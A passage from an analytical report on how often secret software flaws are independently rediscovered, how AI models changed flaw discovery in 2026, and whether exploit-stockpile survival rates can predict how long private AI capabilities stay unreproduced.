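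In both Chromium and Firefox, the flaws that stayed open longer were also more likely to have a second finder. Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to fix flaws in public releases and 12 days to fix flaws that affected only development versions, which mostly testers use. The shares with a second finder were 8.6 and 4.3 percent. In Firefox, flaws in development versions took longer to fix than those in public releases (103 days against 74) and had the higher share (12.4 percent against 9.3). These are only two comparisons, but they fit what one would expect if the window drives the rate. Herr, Schneier and Morris suspected that the window might explain some of the differences between their four products, and left the question to later work.

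A second report can also shorten the window by prompting disclosure, after which nobody else can be counted as a finder. According to CERT/CC, when OpenSSL's maintainers received a second report of Heartbleed, they suspected a leak and quickly made the flaw public.

### Who searches, and with what

Two groups will seldom find the same flaws if they look in different places. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021) compared about 11,600 reports of Chromium flaws from inside Google with 9,500 from outsiders. Outsiders reported relatively more flaws in the user interface, while the internal reports included relatively more memory-handling errors. Automated tools produced nearly two thirds of the internal reports.

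Anyone holding a secret exploit needs to know how often attackers find the same flaws, but there is little evidence on this. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected public releases, compared with 79 percent of the flaws that outside bug hunters reported. In Firefox, 62.5 percent of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26 percent of those reported by outside bug hunters. Attackers exploited Firefox's XPConnect component most often, but bug hunters seldom reported flaws in it.

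Some of this is unsurprising, because an attacker has no use for a flaw in a test version that few people run. The underlying programming errors did not differ significantly between exploited flaws and the rest, but with 55 cases a real difference could easily be missed. The number of exploited flaws is also uncertain, since the team's 2021 paper counted 170 in Chromium alone by searching the bug tracker for keywords. Still, the rate at which bug hunters duplicate one another's work is a poor measure of how often attackers find what bug hunters find, or the reverse.

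Different people find more of the same flaws when they share tools and ideas. Ozment suggests that when somebody describes a new class of flaw, many people look for examples of it in the same popular products. People also converge on new targets. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images, though hardly anyone had previously thought of images as a way to attack a computer.

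### Age and severity

Overlap should also fall as software matures. *The Wolves of Vuln Street* (Siegel and Moussouris, 2017) describes a simulation, first presented in 2015, in which attackers and defenders search the same program. Their finds overlapped by 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in hardened software. These numbers are simulation results that depend on the model's settings, not measurements, and the team had published no formal account of its method by late 2017. The mechanism is still plausible, and simple arithmetic shows how strong it can be.

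Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Ten are easy, and each of two groups has a 50 percent chance of finding any one of them. The other 90 are hard, with a 2 percent chance each. On average, each group finds 6.8 flaws, and the other group also finds about 2.5 of those, an overlap of 37 percent. If the maker fixes the ten easy flaws, each group finds an average of 1.8 of the remaining ones, and the overlap drops to 2 percent, although neither group has changed its methods or effort.

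Atefi and colleagues find some support for this in the browsers, concluding that flaws that survive into public releases are harder to find. Far more outsiders reported flaws in Chromium's public releases than in its development versions (1,297 people against 198), and they had more time to find each flaw before it was fixed, yet the rate of duplicates was only about twice as high.

Severity has no such consistent effect. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs, reported rediscovery rates to the Harvard team of 16.9 percent for its most severe class of flaw, 28.1 percent for the next and 25.8 percent for the third. If that pattern were general, the serious flaws that governments want would be less likely than average to be rediscovered. But Sivagnanam and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Chromium, where critical flaws were the most likely to have a second finder and the chance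 generally fell with severity. In the 2023 study, critical flaws again had the most duplicates, but low-severity flaws had more than high-severity ones. This may be because makers pay more for severe flaws, which attracts searchers, while many minor flaws are easy to spot.

### What a forecaster could know in advance

A forecaster can specify the observation window and the counting rule in the question, for example by asking how likely an outsider is to publicly disclose a given flaw within twelve months if the holder never tells the maker about it. The holder knows the age of the code and whether a widely available tool found the flaw. If one did, someone else running that tool may find it too. The size of the maker's bounty is usually public. Severity is also known, but the evidence conflicts on whether it should raise or lower the estimate. With these facts, a forecaster could reasonably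 rank one flaw as more likely to be rediscovered than another, though none of these studies tested such rankings on new flaws.

The searchers are much harder to predict. Past reports give some idea of how many people are looking at a product, but that number can change quickly. *MobileCybench* (2026) cites figures showing that submissions to bounty platforms have more than doubled since early 2026, as AI agents make reports easier to produce. Groups that never report what they find don't appear in any public count.

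Researchers can also turn their attention to a product without warning. The Android data begin in July 2015, when a security firm announced Stagefright, a set of flaws that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. Several duplicates in the data concern Stagefright or related flaws. A forecaster who looked up Android's age, bounties and record of past flaws in June 2015 would have had no reason to expect a rush of researchers into its media code.

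## Does the old rate still hold now that AI searches for flaws?

The old rate probably no longer holds. The published rates describe people who searched by hand or with fuzzers, and nearly all the records end before AI models could find flaws. In 2026, people using these models disclosed flaws much faster than before, so a secret flaw in widely searched software is now more likely to be found. The size of the increase is uncertain because the new evidence comes from public records and experiments, not from a private stockpile.

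### More searching, with the same tools

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, all equally hard to find, and outsiders find 20 of them a year. A particular secret flaw then has a 2 percent chance of being among them. If AI lets outsiders find 200 a year, the chance rises to 20 percent. But if the program contains 20,000 flaws, 200 finds a year put the chance at only 1 percent. Finding ten times as many flaws makes rediscovery ten times as likely in both cases, but the chance can still be low if the program has many flaws.

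This arithmetic assumes that everyone finds flaws at random. People who give the same model the same code may well get the same flaws back, which would increase the overlap. Sprague (2026) argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who hunt with the same models share those models' blind spots. She runs HackerOne, which depends on human bug hunters, so she has an interest in the argument. If she is right, a stockpile would contain some flaws that almost any user of these models could find and others that hardly any would, and an average rate would describe neither group well.

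### The public record in 2026

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalog of software flaws, for *SoK*, their survey of AI in vulnerability research. The list gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent from July to October 2026.

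Six of the organizations that issue CVE records account for two thirds of the increase, so changes in their practices could explain part of it. The share due to AI is unknown because most records list no tool, though between 2.4 and 2.8 percent of each quarter's records list an AI system as a finder.

The figures for old flaws are more informative, because a flaw that has been in the code for ten years can't be a product of the recent boom in new software. A jump in reports of such flaws mostly reflects better or more extensive searching. Lbath and colleagues found that from July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old each month as they had in 2025. The researchers could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3 percent of the others. In the code whose flaws they could date, they saw no sign that the supply was running out.

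RAND's survival table allows a rough estimate of what such increases would mean for a secret exploit, although Lbath and colleagues don't make one. If a year of searching now finds as many flaws as 2.3 years did before, matching the increase in all records, a new exploit would have about a 31 percent chance of dying in its first year, up from 21 percent. With a sixfold increase, the chance would be about 55 percent. Both estimates depend on AI raising the risk equally for every flaw, which is doubtful if the models tend to miss the same flaws.

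The change can be extreme for a single product such as Firefox. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026. The Harvard team's Firefox data contained 472 flaws from 2012 to 2016. The Harvard count includes only high and critical flaws, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone holding a secret Firefox exploit in April 2026 had good reason to check whether it still worked.

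Far more people now search for flaws, but reported flaws take about as long to fix as before. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' finds to software makers, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The CVE list credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. Duplicate finds should have become more common, since they depend on both how long fixes take and how much searching is done.

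Slow fixing also widens the once-short gap between another party finding a flaw and the maintainers fixing it. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to the maintainers of other people's software, and the maintainers had fixed 165 of the flaws. A stockpiled exploit that relies on one of the remaining flaws still works, and RAND's method would count it as living, even though at least one other party knows about the flaw.

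There is less evidence that attackers and defenders now find the same flaws more often. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. If attackers had already been using many of these extra flaws, the number of exploited flaws should have risen too, but it did not change relative to other large non-Chinese companies. The probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms.

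That fits the idea that flaws are plentiful and that attackers had not been using most of the new finds. It is weaker evidence about stockpiles, since an intelligence agency may hold a flaw for years without using it, or use it without being caught.

Mosk also found that outside researchers shifted toward other companies' products. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favored firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. AI can therefore threaten stockpiled exploits even in software it doesn't search directly.

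### Do different models find the same flaws?

The most detailed test is *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which seven AI models searched for flaws in twelve components of Windows as of December 2025. The models had no source code, no internet access and no hint of where flaws might be. Each model had one attempt per component, averaging about a day, and had to supply a program that crashed the system for every flaw it reported. Removing invalid reports and each model's own duplicates left 248 findings.

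The team then ran the crash programs on the September 2026 version of Windows, and 110 of the findings still worked. They came from 70 different flaws, of which only 16 had been found by more than one model.

That is an overlap of 23 percent, but someone holding a secret flaw needs to know the chance that another model has found it too. The other 54 flaws each had a single finder, so the 16 shared flaws account for 56 of the 110 findings, an average of 3.5 models each. If someone picked one of the 110 findings at random, there would therefore be about an even chance that at least one of the six other models had found the same flaw. This chance is higher than 23 percent because it gives more weight to flaws that many models find, which are also the ones most likely to end up in a stockpile built with AI.

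The models did converge on the same parts of Windows. Three components that read disk images accounted for 75 percent of the 248 findings. For 77 of the 110 surviving findings, another model had already inspected the faulty function by the same point in its search but never reported a flaw there. RAND's exploit developers would have called many of these cases close collisions.

Chance plays a large part in which flaws a model reports. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues ran the strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, eleven times across the twelve components with different analysis tools. These runs produced 125 different flaws that still worked in September. The first experiment had missed 76 of them, and 58 of those 76 appeared in only one run. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran each model twice on the same code. Depending on the model, 35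 to 83 percent of the confirmed flaws found in either run appeared in both.

AI models find easy flaws more consistently than hard ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each scan five times. Of the flaws the models found that Snyk's conventional scanner also flags, 85 percent appeared in all five scans. Only 14 percent of the models' other reports appeared every time, though some of these other reports may have been false alarms.

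A single run by one outsider can therefore miss a flaw that a hundred runs by many outsiders would find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models below the frontier on 95 flaws that AI had originally discovered. The best single model found 65 in four passes, and all the models together found 85 over repeated passes. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 and cost $66. Because AI had already found every flaw in the test, the results are weak evidence about flaws that people discover by reading code.

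Weaker models had more trouble finding harder flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws associated with Mythos Preview, giving each model three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. The models tested are no longer the best available, and open-weight models have since gained much of this ability.

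### Why 58 of 228 is not an annual rate

Kim and colleagues counted 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in the twelve components between January and September 2026. All of them were present in the December version that the models searched, and the models' findings matched 58 of them, or 25 percent. This share may not be comparable to RAND's figure, though it resembles a rediscovery rate of a quarter in nine months.

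Microsoft took nine months to publish the fixes, while the models searched each component for about a day. The share of fixes they matched depends on how many models the team ran and how much computing it paid for, and more runs would have raised it. Microsoft or someone reporting to it had also already found all 228 flaws, whereas a stockpile owner wants to know what share of privately held flaws others will find.

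The same data can be used to estimate roughly how fast a private collection of flaws would shrink. Suppose a group had held all the models' findings in December 2025. By September 2026, Microsoft's updates would have blocked 138 of the 248 findings. If each of the 58 matching fixes removed one flaw, the group would have started with about 128 different flaws (those 58 plus the 70 flaws that survived) and lost 45 percent of them in nine months. Kim and colleagues do not make this calculation. By comparison, RAND's table shows a loss of 21 percent in an exploit's first twelve months.

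The flaws an agency would most want were lost at a higher rate. Of the 64 that could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges, only ten still worked in September. Most of the losses probably came late in the period, since 171 of the 228 fixes appeared from July onward.

The 45 percent figure is an estimate for a hypothetical stockpile. The AI models that found its flaws date from 2026, and Microsoft had access to Mythos Preview for part of the period, so it may have found the same flaws with similar tools. Some updates also stopped a program from triggering a crash without fixing the underlying flaw. A stockpile built by skilled people in 2025 might have lost a much smaller share.

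The overlap could also be inflated because a model trained on a description of a fix might repeat the known flaw instead of discovering it independently. To check for this, the team dated every fix by comparing successive versions of each Windows component, then compared those dates with each model's training cutoff. If a developer had not published the cutoff, the team used the model's release date. They flagged 27 of the 248 findings, or 11 percent, as possibly repeated from training data.

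They also tested whether models did better on flaws fixed before their training data ended, as would be expected if the models were recalling those flaws. They found no clear difference. The odds of a match for later fixes were 0.92 times those for earlier ones, with a 95 percent interval of 0.46 to 1.83. That range doesn't rule out a moderate effect, but so few findings were flagged that recall can't account for most of the 58 matches.

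### Duplicate reports

People who handle incoming reports describe a sudden rise in both reports and duplicates. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's private security list. The list received two or three reports a week two years earlier, and five to ten a day in 2026, most of them correct. Pairs of people reporting the same bug had become a daily occurrence, which Tarreau called "something that never happened before". Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

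Volume alone could explain much of this. Tarreau's figures imply a roughly twentyfold increase in reports. The number of possible pairs of reports grows with the square of the number of reports, so it would rise about 400-fold. A list that used to receive one duplicate a year would then receive more than one a day, even if everyone searched independently. The share of reports that are duplicates would rise only about twentyfold.

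The timing suggests that shared tools matter too. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, AI-found bugs surface with several researchers at once, "often on the same day". If the finders had nothing in common, their reports should be spread across the weeks before a fix. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public, so a stockpile owner loses the grace period between a private report and an announcement.

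A case in October 2026 resembled Heartbleed. Within six weeks, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed disclosure date. The Hacker News names the finders as the security firms Wiz and Calif and the AI developer OpenAI.

Measured duplicate rates for 2026 are hard to find. The software company Elastic writes in *Agents vs. agents* that it received more than 1,390 bounty reports in the first half of the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* lists duplicates among the problems that AI-assisted reports have brought. Neither the report count nor the complaint about duplicates can replace the 10.8 percent that the Harvard team calculated for Chrome. A new rate would also need a stricter definition of independence, because two people who run the same model on the same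 code are in some ways more like one finder than two.

### Longer windows

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which bounty hunters and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Attackers win more of these races if a bounty platform's rules discourage honest hunters. RAND's low collision rate suggests that the two sides seldom look for the same flaws, but Oyama and colleagues reply that this objection weakens over longer periods because collisions add up, from under 1 percent at 90 days to about 40 percent over fourteen years.

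This is a comment on the limits of their model rather than a result from it, and RAND calculated the two figures differently. RAND's survival table, which follows each exploit from its creation, supports the same conclusion more clearly.

The argument is stronger if AI makes searching faster. If outsiders now search several times as effectively, holding a flaw for six months could carry the same risk of rediscovery that holding it for several years did before. For an operation lasting a few days, that risk may still be small enough to ignore.

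### Measuring a stockpile again

Specialists writing in 2026 still rely on RAND's records. Lbath and colleagues cite the 5.7 percent figure as an estimate of how often others rediscover privately held flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite the same study on how long zero-days survive, and Oyama and colleagues cite it on collisions. If anyone has measured a private stockpile since 2017, the result is not widely known.

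Checking BUSBY's old exploits again would take little effort, but it wouldn't show whether the old rate still holds. RAND counted 66 as still secret in March 2016. At RAND's average rate of loss, only about 15 would have remained secret ten years later, too few to measure AI's effect after that.

A new study would need a larger and more recent collection of flaws, with the date and method of each discovery. It should report losses by calendar quarter, since an average over 2024 to 2026 would mix two very different periods. About 200 flaws would be enough for a useful first estimate. If 30 percent were lost within a year, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, or somewhat more if many were lost together. The researchers would also need software makers to reveal which flaws they knew about but had not disclosed, because public disclosures now cover even less of what other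 people know.

A stockpile owner could get earlier evidence by running current models repeatedly on the software that contains its secret flaws, without telling them where to look. The flaws the models found would be the ones most exposed to other people with the same tools. The owner would have to run open-weight models on its own computers, since sending the code to a closed model could reveal to that model's developer what the owner was looking for.

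## What would the exploit rate predict for an AI capability, and which assumptions fail?

If outsiders reproduced AI capabilities at the rate at which they exposed BUSBY's stockpile, a private capability would have an even chance of staying private for about 11.7 years. That prediction rests on six assumptions, all doubtful for AI. Most of the errors make the predicted delay too long. A few don't change its length but make its end more damaging. For outsiders with little money, the predicted delay may be too short.

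### Why the comparison is tempting

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and held back the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared misuse. It described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security industry's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that OpenAI's critics also borrowed ideas from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several.

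The comparison has merit because secrecy doesn't prevent independent discovery in either case. Everyone with a copy of a program also has its flaws, so others can find a flaw that its first finder keeps secret. According to *Taking Stock*, it is reasonable to assume that people will find any flaw more than once, given enough time. Similarly, if a certain combination of computing power, data and training methods produces a model that can write exploits, it will do so for anyone who tries it. A developer can guard its model file and methods, but it can't stop others from running similar experiments.

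In both fields, many skilled people are searching, and a hint speeds them up. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced exploit developer who hears that a bug exists in a specific piece of code can often find it from that alone. Many of these researchers therefore avoid discussing such code, even hypothetically. One compared the rush that follows a disclosure to children's soccer, where every player chases the ball.

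### The transfer in numbers

Suppose outsiders reproduce a fraction r of private capabilities each year, and the hazard h is constant. Then

h = −ln(1 − r)

median wait = ln 2 / h

chance of reproduction within t years = 1 − exp(−ht)

For r = 0.0576, the hazard is 0.0593 per year, so the median wait is 0.693/0.0593 = 11.7 years. The table shows the same calculation for other exploit rates.

| Source of the rate | Rate per year | Median wait | Chance within seven months |
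|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's stockpile in a typical year | 5.76% | 11.7 years | 3.4% |
| BUSBY's exploits, survival analysis | 13.5% | 4.8 years | 8.1% |
| Android flaws | 21.9% | 2.8 years | 13.4% |
| Hypothetical stock of AI-found Windows flaws, 2026 | 55% | 10 months | 37% |

The Android row is only an illustration, because 21.9 percent is the share of flaws that had a second finder before a fix, not a yearly rate. The Windows row extrapolates to a full year from an estimated loss of 45 percent in nine months.

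A few cases could contradict these predictions fairly quickly. Suppose outsiders matched three unrelated capabilities within seven months each. At 5.76 percent a year, the probability of all three is 0.034³, or about 1 in 25,000. It is about 1 in 400 at the Android rate and 1 in 19 at the 2026 Windows rate. A short run of fast reproductions would be strong evidence against the older exploit rates, but not against a rate from the period when AI searches for flaws.

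Even a rate that fits the record might fit by accident, which would give us no reason to expect it to keep fitting. Ablon and Bogart warned that their results apply only to data similar to their own. Whether a private AI capability is similar enough depends on how it differs from a stock of software flaws.

### From a share to a waiting time

The 5.76 percent figure is a share of a collection of exploits, so it gives a waiting time for a single exploit only if every exploit faces the same risk of rediscovery.

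Two stockpiles of 100 exploits can each lose six in the first year, even if most of their exploits will last for very different lengths of time. In the first stockpile, every exploit has a 6 percent chance of being lost each year, so half are gone after about 11 years. In the second, six exploits rely on flaws so obvious that someone finds them all within the year, while the other 94 last forever because they rely on code that nobody will ever read.

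BUSBY's stock was somewhere in between, with a much higher risk for exploits in their first year than for older ones.

AI developers hold back capabilities that look powerful, and rivals are usually working toward the same ones because they are also valuable. Such a capability is more like one of the obvious flaws than one of the 94 in unread code, so the 5.76 percent figure is too low and the delay it predicts is too long. BUSBY's first-year risk of 21 percent is a better starting point, though it is still a figure for software flaws.

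### The same flaw or the same ability

The main reason the exploit rate is misleading is probably that it counts only rediscoveries of the same flaw, whereas another developer can reproduce an AI capability by any method that gives the same ability.

Ablon and Bogart report that some customers ask exploit developers for a way into a particular target and add "I don't care how". Exploit teams estimated that finding a usable flaw takes about a month on average, and BUSBY's researchers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Together, the two steps take roughly 52 days and cost about $30,000 in labor. Ablon and Bogart conclude that a serious attacker can obtain a zero-day for nearly any target at a manageable price.

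They don't compare this with their survival estimates, which give a particular flaw an even chance of staying secret for nearly five years. A skilled team can gain the same access through a different flaw in about 52 days, so rediscovering the flaw takes more than thirty times as long as reproducing the ability. The 52 days leave out failed searches and setting up a test laboratory, and some targets are much harder. One group had been examining the same product for 18 months. Even if the true figure were ten times as long, it would still be well under the life of a typical flaw.

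If a dead exploit chained several flaws together, its owner can sometimes revive it by replacing the flaw that became public. BUSBY's records would still show a death, even though the owner soon regained access.

With several independent routes to the same capability, the hazards add up. If k routes each have hazard h, the median wait is

ln 2 / (k × h)

A median of seven months would require about 20 routes at BUSBY's stockpile rate, or about eight at the rate from the survival analysis. An outsider might train a larger model, distill the original, build better tools around a weaker model or steal the file, and each of these has many variants. But the routes are not fully independent. If most need the same chips, a shortage delays them together, and the formula overstates the effect of having many routes.

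However, an outsider who can't pay for a large training run and has no published model to start from could take longer to reproduce an AI capability than to rediscover a typical software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe note that finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, partly because programmers keep producing new flaws. One person with a laptop can also find a flaw in a web browser by chance, which can't happen with a frontier AI model.

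### A hazard that rises

Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant hazard for exploits, under which a secret that has lasted five years is as safe as a new one. If the hazard falls with age, as their life table suggests, the older secret is safer, because its long survival is a sign that the flaw is hard to find.

An AI capability that has long gone unreproduced is not therefore likely to stay that way, because reproducing it gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two causes. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. As time passes, more people can therefore afford a given level of performance, which Pilz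 and colleagues call an access effect.

If the hazard starts at BUSBY's 0.0593 and doubles every year instead of staying constant, the median wait falls from 11.7 years to 3.2, but the chance of reproduction within seven months rises only from 3.4 to 4.2 percent. A rising hazard rules out very long delays but has little effect on the first few months, so it can't by itself explain why outsiders would match a capability almost immediately.

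The chance that a particular outsider reproduces a capability may not rise smoothly. If reproducing it costs $100 million and the outsider has $10 million, the chance is close to zero until the cost has fallen tenfold, and may then rise quickly. An average over all outsiders doesn't show this. The exploit rate would overstate the risk from such an outsider before the cost falls that far and understate it later.

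Leading developers can delay rivals by keeping improvements secret, since the rivals' costs then fall more slowly. A developer with a large budget can also use the savings from cheaper training to build a better model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. It can then keep its lead while its older capabilities spread, so rivals can reproduce last year's private capability on schedule without catching up. The leader has less room to move ahead where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a large budget brings almost no advantage for that task.

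### Many capabilities at once

The exploit model treats each loss as a separate event. When someone finds one flaw in a stockpile of 200, the other 199 exploits usually still work.

AI capabilities tend to arrive together. Mythos Preview's hacking skills, for example, were a by-product of general improvements. A rival that made similar improvements could gain those skills along with others that Anthropic had never announced. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word, from capabilities, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves continuously, but capabilities may emerge abruptly and are harder to predict.

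Suppose a developer has ten private capabilities, each with a 5.76 percent chance of being reproduced within a year. If the ten are independent, there is a 45 percent chance that outsiders reproduce at least one, and practically no chance that they reproduce all ten. If one new rival model would reproduce all ten together, there is a 6 percent chance that this happens within the year, and otherwise none are reproduced.

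Bundling alone doesn't change the expected delay before rivals reproduce any one capability. But a developer with ten capabilities can't count on keeping the other nine to itself when a rival reproduces one. Bundling also makes the timing uneven. For example, a rival that completes a major model every six months has about two good chances a year to match a capability, and much smaller chances in between.

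The contrast with exploits is one of degree. Some researchers look for a single pattern of programming mistake in many different products. According to Ablon and Bogart, if someone else discovers the pattern, such a researcher can lose their capability "in one fell swoop". One researcher counted these patterns among their most important intellectual property. A stock of exploits built around a few such patterns would share some of the risk that an AI developer faces.

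### After someone else has it

Shevlane and Dafoe observe that once someone discloses a flaw, programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users, so the exploit stops working on updated machines for everyone who held it. Disclosure therefore starts to reduce the danger, but many people don't install updates. Ablon and Bogart cite a finding that the Conficker worm still infected nearly a million machines six years after its discovery.

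When another party reproduces an AI capability, the danger increases, because that party can now use it and the first developer can't withdraw it. No patch removes the capability itself. A better comparison than a software exploit might be a 2003 discovery that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, in which a researcher showed how to work out the master key for a large building from a single ordinary key. Owners had no simple and complete remedy except to replace the master-key system.

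Shevlane and Dafoe therefore argue that AI researchers can't assume, as security researchers often can, that publication helps defenders more than attackers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) leans toward the same view of publishing AI models, but calls it tentative because so many factors affect which side benefits more. To help defenders prepare, Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leading models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but they warn that fields such as biotechnology may greatly favor attackers.

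This doesn't change how long the first outsider needs, but it makes overestimating the delay more harmful, since defenders who expect five years and get one may leave most of their work undone. Overestimating an exploit's life mainly means that its owner loses the use of it sooner than expected, although the public is at risk if an attacker finds the flaw first.

Once a patch is out, people have little reason to look for the same flaw. By contrast, when a developer publishes a model with an AI capability, later outsiders have a shorter wait because anyone can get the capability by downloading a file. Pilz and colleagues call this kind of spread irreversible.

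The exploit rate also leaves out the kind of reproduction a leading lab might worry about most, in which a rival matches the capability and keeps its own model closed. This is like a second intelligence agency finding a flaw and telling nobody, and BUSBY's records count such a flaw as still secret. A delay calculated from those records therefore overestimates, by an unknown amount, how long it will take the first rival to have the capability.

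### Knowing that it can be done

BUSBY didn't announce which products it could break into, so the rates from its records describe secrets that outsiders had no particular reason to look for. A developer that announces a private capability, however, tells its rivals that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is.

This can change which projects rivals think are worth funding. Suppose building a capability would cost $100 million and bring in $300 million if it worked. If a rival thinks the chance of success is 20 percent, it expects a return of $60 million and doesn't start. After another developer announces that it has the capability, the rival may raise its estimate to 80 percent. The expected return is then $240 million, so the rival goes ahead, even though it has learned nothing about the method.

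Announcements often reveal something about the method too. Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview for hacking, from which competitors could infer that they might not need a special technique and could continue with what they were doing.

An announcement therefore shortens the delay, but nobody has measured by how much. A researcher can learn where to look from a hint about a software flaw, but an announcement about an AI capability may reveal only that the goal is reachable. It also matters little to a rival already pursuing the same goal at full speed. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. The same probably holds for announcements. The strongest labs would have tried anyway and the weakest can't act on the news, so an announcement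 should most affect well-funded groups somewhat behind the leaders.

A developer could avoid giving the hint by saying nothing about the capability, but defenders who don't know it exists have no reason to prepare for it.

### Two hundred exploits and one capability

An agency with 200 exploits that loses 5.76 percent of them a year can expect to lose about 12 in the first year. If the losses are independent, there is a 95 percent chance that the number will fall between about 5 and 18, so the agency can plan for it. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers produces about four working exploits a year. Three such researchers could replace the expected losses, and would cost about $630,000 a year at the salary and overhead that Ablon and Bogart assume.

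An AI developer with one private capability can't spread its risk in this way. At the same rate, it has a 6 percent chance of losing its whole advantage in the first year and otherwise loses nothing. It also can't replace that advantage by hiring three people.

The last column of the table changes two of the assumptions. In it, outsiders have three independent routes to the capability, each starting at BUSBY's hazard, and the hazard doubles every year. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

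| Years passed | Exploits left of 200 | Chance the capability is still private at the exploit rate | The same chance with three routes and a doubling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 94% | 77% |
| 2 | 178 | 89% | 46% |
| 3 | 167 | 84% | 17% |
| 5 | 149 | 74% | under 0.1% |

The median wait in the last column is 1.9 years instead of 11.7. Two modest changes explain the whole difference, and the calculation leaves out announcements and the intense competition for valuable capabilities. After five years, the agency still has three quarters of its stock of exploits, but the developer has almost certainly lost its lead in that capability.

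### Where the exploit model may still fit

The exploit model should work best for a secret that resembles a software flaw. Outsiders would have to find that exact secret without knowing it exists, and finding it wouldn't get easier each year.

A jailbreak that relies on one obscure weakness in one closed model is a reasonable candidate for comparison with secret software exploits. Someone else has to find the same weakness, the holder has reason to keep quiet, and the developer can try to fix the weakness after learning of it. Another candidate is a small training trick that cuts one lab's computing costs by a few percent and leaves no visible sign in its products.

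Even then, the answer depends on whether the holder wants to protect the training trick itself or the advantage it gives. The trick might stay secret for ten years, but a rival could find a different one next year that saves just as much. In that case, the exploit model would correctly predict how long the trick stays secret but overestimate how long the advantage lasts.

For a new secret of this kind, BUSBY's first-year risk of 21 percent is a better starting point than 5.76 percent. The estimate should be higher if outsiders can use AI to search, or if unusually many people are looking. A jailbreak for a popular chatbot probably faces a much higher risk, since any user can look for one.

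## How long have advanced AI capabilities gone unreproduced?

Outsiders have usually taken months to reproduce advanced AI capabilities. In 2026, the best open-weight models typically matched a closed model's results about four to eight months after its release, and rival closed labs were faster. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, was a harder test for outsiders, but OpenAI overtook it on important benchmarks within about eleven weeks. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that built browser exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. As of November, however, no open-weight model had publicly matched Mythos Preview's record of finding flaws in code that experts had studied for years.

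### Hacking skills before the April jump

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

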